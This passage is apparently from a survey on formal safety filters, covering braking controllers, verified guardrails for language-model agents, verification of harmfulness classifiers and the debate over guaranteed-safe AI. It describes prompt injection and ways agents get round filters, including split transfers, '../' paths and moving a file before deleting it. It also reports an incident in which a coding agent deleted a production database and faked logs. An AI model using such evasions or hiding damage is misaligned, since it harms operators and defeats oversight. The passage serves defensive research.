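An alarm helps only if the car is in a state from which the fallback still works. Jackson and colleagues describe these states as the recovery region of the Simplex architecture, a standard design that switches from a complex controller to a simpler, carefully built one. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the recovery region begins at a gap of 40 m if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and at 50 m if they deliver 4 m/s². If the gap is 45 m when a rain sensor correctly reports that the brakes are down to 4 m/s², the car brakes at once and still hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, because the fallback also relied on the brakes delivering 5 m/s².

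The filter could avoid this by always using the wet-road threshold of 65.4 m, but the car would then have to keep that distance on dry roads too. With the sensor, the car can use the shorter distance until rain begins. This is safe only if the alarm comes while the gap is still large enough for the weaker brakes.

Full braking can also endanger people the contract does not mention. Suppose another car follows 20 m behind at the same speed, with equally good brakes and a driver who takes 1.5 s to react. If the first car brakes fully, the second will hit it with a speed difference of 7.5 m/s. The filter's guarantee still holds, since it covers only the obstacle ahead, but if the alarm was false, the filter caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Braking at 3 m/s² would give the second driver enough room to stop, but the filter would have to intervene much earlier, at a gap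 of 83.75 m instead of 54.35 m.

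## Safety filters for language-model agents and general-purpose AI

Filters are attractive for language-model agents because a filter on a computer can often just refuse to run a command, whereas a car cannot always stop safely. In these agents, a language model works on a task by proposing tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like run a command, send an email or change a database record. Ordinary software carries out each call and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next one. The filter sits between the model and the tools.

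A proof about such a filter treats the model as an adversary that may propose any call. Attackers can cause harmful calls through prompt injection, by placing instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Agents also cause damage without an attacker. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 incidents involving AI agents and language models. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze and created false logs to hide the deletion. They argue that the software around the model should enforce safety, because training makes safe behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

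### A proof that covers every sequence of requests

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, require the agent to submit each request in a fixed format. A translation table turns the request into a formula. An SMT solver then checks whether the logical and arithmetic conditions in this formula, the current state and the policy can all hold at once. If they can't, the filter blocks the request. Otherwise the system executes it.

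The theorem states that if the first state satisfies the policy, every later state does too. The proof is an induction on the number of requests, much like the one for the braking car:

1. The first state satisfies the policy by assumption.
2. Suppose the state after k requests satisfies it. If the solver finds a contradiction in the next request, nothing happens and the state stays the same.
3. If the solver finds no contradiction, the system executes the request. The new state satisfies the policy, provided that execution does exactly what the formula describes.

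In the main example, an agent may send at most 500 a day. The state records the total sent so far, the limit and the agent's privilege level, which starts at 1. The policy requires the total to stay within the limit, and it allows a limit other than 500 only at privilege level 10 or above. An agent that wants to send 600 might split it into three transfers of 200. A filter that checked each transfer alone would pass all three, but this one blocks the third because the total would reach 600. The agent also can't raise the limit, because its privilege level is too low.

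In step 3, "no contradiction" means that at least one outcome consistent with the request satisfies the policy, whereas safety requires that every such outcome does. The two conditions are equivalent only if the request fixes every quantity in the policy. The published rule for changing the limit gives the new limit and the new total but not the new privilege level, so, taken literally, it would let the solver assume a level of 10 and accept the change. Wu and colleagues use the old level in their argument, which avoids the problem. A safer design executes a request only if the solver finds that it cannot lead to a state that violates the policy, so that a forgotten quantity causes a refusal instead of a breach.

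The filter made no mistakes in tests with five language models. Access rules that ignored earlier requests were right in only half of the runs for four of the models, and a language model acting as judge was right in 43% to 100% of runs. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, not as statistical evidence. The filter's solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge.

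### The two premises

The proof assumes that the structured request accurately describes what the system will do, that the agent cannot alter the policy or the record of the state, and that every call goes through the filter.

Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach is a familiar problem in computer security. Engineers can run the checker under a separate account and give the agent no tool that bypasses it. The guarantee then depends on all the software that keeps the agent and the checker apart. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lists what its filter relies on, including the operating system's kernel, command-tracing software, and a network proxy. The paper excludes attacks on the kernel.

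The record of the state must also be accurate. If somebody else sends money from the same account, the recorded total is too low and the filter allows too much. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore reads the live database before each decision. It never treats text in a tool's output as evidence, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a note that says the customer has already agreed.

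The premise that requests faithfully describe what will happen is harder to justify. The filter acts on that description, so it depends on this premise just as the car depends on accurate perception.

### A rule about deleting files

Suppose an agent works in the folder `/work` and may delete only files in `/work/tmp`. The checker looks at the path in each deletion request and allows the request only if the path begins with `/work/tmp/`. We can prove that, whatever the model proposes, the system never executes a deletion request with any other path. The report in `/work/report.txt` can still disappear:

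| Request | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `/work/tmp/old.log` | allow | The log is gone, as intended. |
| Delete `/work/report.txt` | block | The report is safe. |
| Delete `/work/tmp/../report.txt` | allow | The report is gone. |
| Run `cleanup.py` | allow | The script may delete anything. |
| Move the report to `/work/tmp`, then delete it there | allow both | The report is gone. |
| Replace the report with an empty file | allow | The file remains, but its contents are gone. |

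In the third row, the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path leads out of `/work/tmp`. The request does not match its effect, and the script has the same problem. The checker can resolve the dots before it compares paths, but it can't determine what a script will do from its name.

If a filter lets an agent move files and delete anything inside `/work/tmp`, the agent can destroy a file stored elsewhere by moving it into that folder and then deleting it. A proof about single calls misses this, but a proof about the state catches it. The invariant to prove is that every file outside `/work/tmp` at the start is still there, which requires each tool to preserve it. Deleting files inside the folder preserves the invariant, but moving a file from its original place breaks it, so the proof fails and shows that the filter lacks a rule about moves.

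The agent could empty the report without violating even this invariant, because the file would still exist. Requiring the contents to stay the same too would prevent the agent from ever editing anything. People probably meant "do not lose work that somebody needs", which a formula about paths cannot express. The rule may also allow too much inside `/work/tmp`, which could hold the only copy of last night's results.

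### Looking at effects instead of descriptions

To handle the mismatch between requests and effects, Sistla and colleagues' system first runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, records its calls to the operating system and holds back its network requests. If the policy permits the effects, the system makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. This method would not work for the braking car, which cannot try out a manoeuvre and then undo it.

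This rule would catch most of the tricks in the table. The system still records a deletion when `cleanup.py` performs it, and it counts a move as a copy followed by a deletion, so the rule would also stop the agent from moving the report. Preventing the agent from emptying the report would require a separate rule.

The system also tracks where data goes. In one example, an agent may upload a public report but not a sensitive inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and then tries the same upload command again. The filter allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the report inherited the label "sensitive" from the inventory. The operating system's records do not show which data a program copied where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, the system treats the second file as having the first file's label. This over-approximation causes some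 false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They can prove, for example, that under a given policy no sequence of actions, however long, accesses the network after reading a sensitive file. They have no such proof for the step that translates operating-system calls into the policy's terms. To test that step, they generate random file operations with known effects, carry them out in many ways, and compare the filter's decisions with the correct ones.

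On two collections of coding tasks, the filter blocked every attack within its scope and stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through databases and background programs that the system cannot trace, as well as attacks that are harmful only because of what the data mean.

### Rules about earlier events

Many rules depend on what has already happened, such as "change an order only after the customer has confirmed this exact change". Sankar and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic and prove in Lean that their checker allows a call only if the policy permits it given the history. If information is missing, the checker refuses the call.

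The tests covered five small and medium-sized language models on simulated customer service tasks. The filter reduced the number of executed tool calls that broke the formal policy from at least 33 to zero. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the filter only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also told the agent which rule the call had broken. A language model that judged the runs against the original written policy found breaches in 6.5% of runs with the filter and 9.7% without it. Some of the breaches it reported with the filter were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements that the formal policy left out.

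In a second test, which used prompt injection, the filter cut the success rate of attacks placed directly in the agent's instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. The filter let agents read data but not change anything, which blocked many ordinary tasks as well as attacks. In telecom, where tasks rarely required changes, agents still completed about 75% of them. Because the filter checks only tool calls, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of runs in customer service and travel.

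Some filters for cars replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Sankar and colleagues tried a similar method on recorded refusals. Of 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, a search found an alternative for 88 and proved that the policy allows it. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method instead. The agents never received the suggestions, so the effect on their work is unknown.

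### Policies written by language models

Writing a formal policy by hand takes a lot of work, so several groups leave it to a language model. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn a plain-language request into a policy program and a set of conditions that the program must satisfy. A verifier then proves that the program satisfies the conditions. However, because the same model writes both, they can share the same misreading of the request. If the request is "protect customers' files" and the model takes this to mean files with "customer" in their name, the program can satisfy the conditions and still leave most of the files unprotected. Miculicich and colleagues say that users must check the conditions themselves.

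In tests by Miculicich and colleagues, no attacks succeeded against the finished VeriGuard system. A language model that judged each action directly, without a formal policy, also stopped every attack. With one of the underlying models, however, agents guarded this way completed only 40.2% of their tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so the tests do not show that the proofs prevented any attacks. When the system only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, which shows why a monitor needs the power to block actions.

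A policy can also forbid too much. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. An earlier group had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues ran automatic checks for invalid, contradictory and vacuous rules, and had a second language model judge whether the translation kept the meaning. When they replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the translation blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They count this as wider coverage of the policy, and some of those runs did break its rules. But blocking every change would score 100%, and they did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

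People also write faulty checks. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined programs that decide whether an agent has finished its work, and found 47 that had passed review but accepted the work even when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. One program, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from its list of real ones, so it never examined an invented citation in an unfamiliar format. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work in the test set but missed 23.3% of the cases with a new kind of damage.

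*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy change while the agent is in use. A language model proposes new rules in response to reported mistakes. A verifier accepts them only if they have a valid form and no two rules give opposite decisions on the same event. A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong, so it also needs a record of success before it takes effect. The system counts the cases that support or contradict the rule and uses them to calculate an upper bound on its error rate. If every error rate is equally likely at the outset, a rule needs 58 supporting cases and no contradicting ones to bring the 95% bound below 5%. The bound applies to future cases only if they resemble past ones, and an attacker will try to make them differ.

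By the end of three tests, active rules covered about 80% to 89% of events. In a full deployment, a language model decides the rest, and the guarantees do not apply to those decisions.

### Translating the request

Some filters still use a learned component between the request and the policy. Nguyen and colleagues use a language model to turn each event into fixed fields, such as who receives the data and how sensitive they are. Miculicich and colleagues use one to extract the values that the policy program needs. If the model labels a confidential file as public, the policy applies its rules correctly to a false input, just as the braking filter did when it read a 50 m gap as 55 m. An attacker may also be able to cause such an error, because the model can read text that the attacker wrote.

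The designs differ mainly in where they rely on a language model:

| Design | Who writes the policy | What translates the request | What the proofs or automatic checks cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | people | fixed table | every state satisfies the policy |
| Sistla and colleagues | people | software that traces effects | the policy keeps stated invariants |
| Sankar and colleagues | language model, corrected by people | fixed program that also reads the database | decisions match the policy |
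| Mondl and colleagues | language model | fixed format for each tool | rules are valid and consistent |
| Miculicich and colleagues | language model | language model | the policy program meets its conditions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | language model | language model | rules are valid and do not conflict |

Even a filter that is a fixed program may rely on a learned model for some of its inputs. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, a language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm a change, and it sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. Using several of these filters in one agent also requires a proof that they work together. Ng and colleagues give a rule for combining monitors, but it applies only when no two monitors share events, because monitors that do can block each other.

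### Classifiers that judge content

A list of permitted calls cannot prevent an agent from writing something harmful. Developers therefore train classifiers to score text for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and they block text that scores above a threshold. Proving that such a filter works would require a formal definition of harmful text, which nobody has.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, May 2026) works with the numbers inside the network. Before the last step, the network has turned the text into a list of numbers x. The last step calculates w·x + b, with fixed weights w and a constant b, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues draw a box around the points x for known harmful texts and check whether every point in the box scores above the threshold. They only need to check the corner with the lowest score, which has the smallest value in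 the box wherever the weight is positive and the largest wherever it is negative.

For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and suppose two harmful texts are represented by the points (1, 0) and (3, 1). Their scores are 0.88 and 0.99, so a threshold of 0.8 catches both. The lowest-scoring corner of the box around them, (1, 1), scores only 0.73, so the proof fails even though there may be no text at that corner.

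Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise toxic language, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each classifier, they tried a single box and several smaller ones, with two ways of setting the threshold. Every configuration contained points that score too low, which they call safety holes. Empty corners are one reason, but some known harmful texts also scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. One such text inside a box makes the proof fail, so the result partly reflects the classifiers' mistakes on known examples.

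The best of the three classifiers labelled 98.5% of 200 test texts correctly, but a box built from its known harmful texts contained only 23% of new harmful texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered the other 77%. The method also covers only the last step of the network, not how the network turns text into numbers. Kezins and colleagues then fitted probability distributions to the harmful points. They estimated that, at the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, the classifiers catch 90%, 80% and 55% of the modelled harmful cases.

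### Guarantees for AI in the open world

The guardrails above protect files, accounts and databases, but some researchers want guarantees about AI's effects on the world in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia, proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

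The best argument for the proposal is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and a capable system might behave well only while people are testing it. A proof does not have this weakness, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could therefore build the world model and search for the proof, while people would need only to trust a small proof checker and review the model and the specification. Developers in aviation and nuclear power must already justify a numerical limit on the risk of disaster, and the proposal would hold AI to a similar standard.

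Andrew Dickson replied the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Every proof depends on its model, and Dickson argues that no model is close to accurate for the dangers that worry people most. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, for example, we would have to predict what it does in a human body, which involves far more detail than anyone can measure or simulate. The well-known successes of formal verification concern software and simple machines. An AI able to supply the missing models might be so advanced that the danger would already have arrived. Even a correct proof about a physical device would need continual inspections to check for tampering.

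Supporters can answer that an over-approximation, such as the minimum deceleration assumed for the car's brakes, is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models that leave many outcomes open, as long as the real one is among them. They also suggest watching for observations that contradict the model and switching to a safe mode when one occurs.

This answer works if somebody can find a limit that is true and narrow enough to be useful. Engineers can measure one for brakes, but it is hard to say what the limit would be for an agent that writes to people. If the model includes everything a person could do after reading a message, it includes disastrous reactions, and the filter has to block every message. If the model leaves those reactions out, the proof assumes what it was supposed to show. The safe mode helps only if the contradiction appears early enough, which is doubtful for a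 pathogen or a message that has already gone out.

Another reply is to use AI only where good models exist, such as in running a power grid, and to let it act only through a verified filter. Dickson's objection is weaker there because engineers already have models of power grids and can measure their state. But this restriction would protect the public only if developers accepted it, and general-purpose agents already work with email, web pages and arbitrary programs.

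Both approaches have funding. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on Dalrymple's proposal. LawZero is pursuing a version that estimates the probability of harm. Its Bayesian bound holds only if one of the hypotheses it considers is true, so this version also depends on an adequate world model.

The proofs published in 2026 are much narrower than the original ambition. Sistla and colleagues and Sankar and colleagues prove properties of policies and checkers for particular tools. Akinwande and colleagues' proofs about vision-based braking cover generated images of one traffic situation. Wu and colleagues cite the danger of AI escaping human control as a reason for their filter, but their worked proofs cover a transfer limit and a small simulated company network. They acknowledge that an agent can exploit any danger the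 policy omits, and they recommend the method for "enumerable, non-negotiable rights" rather than for broad commercial rules.
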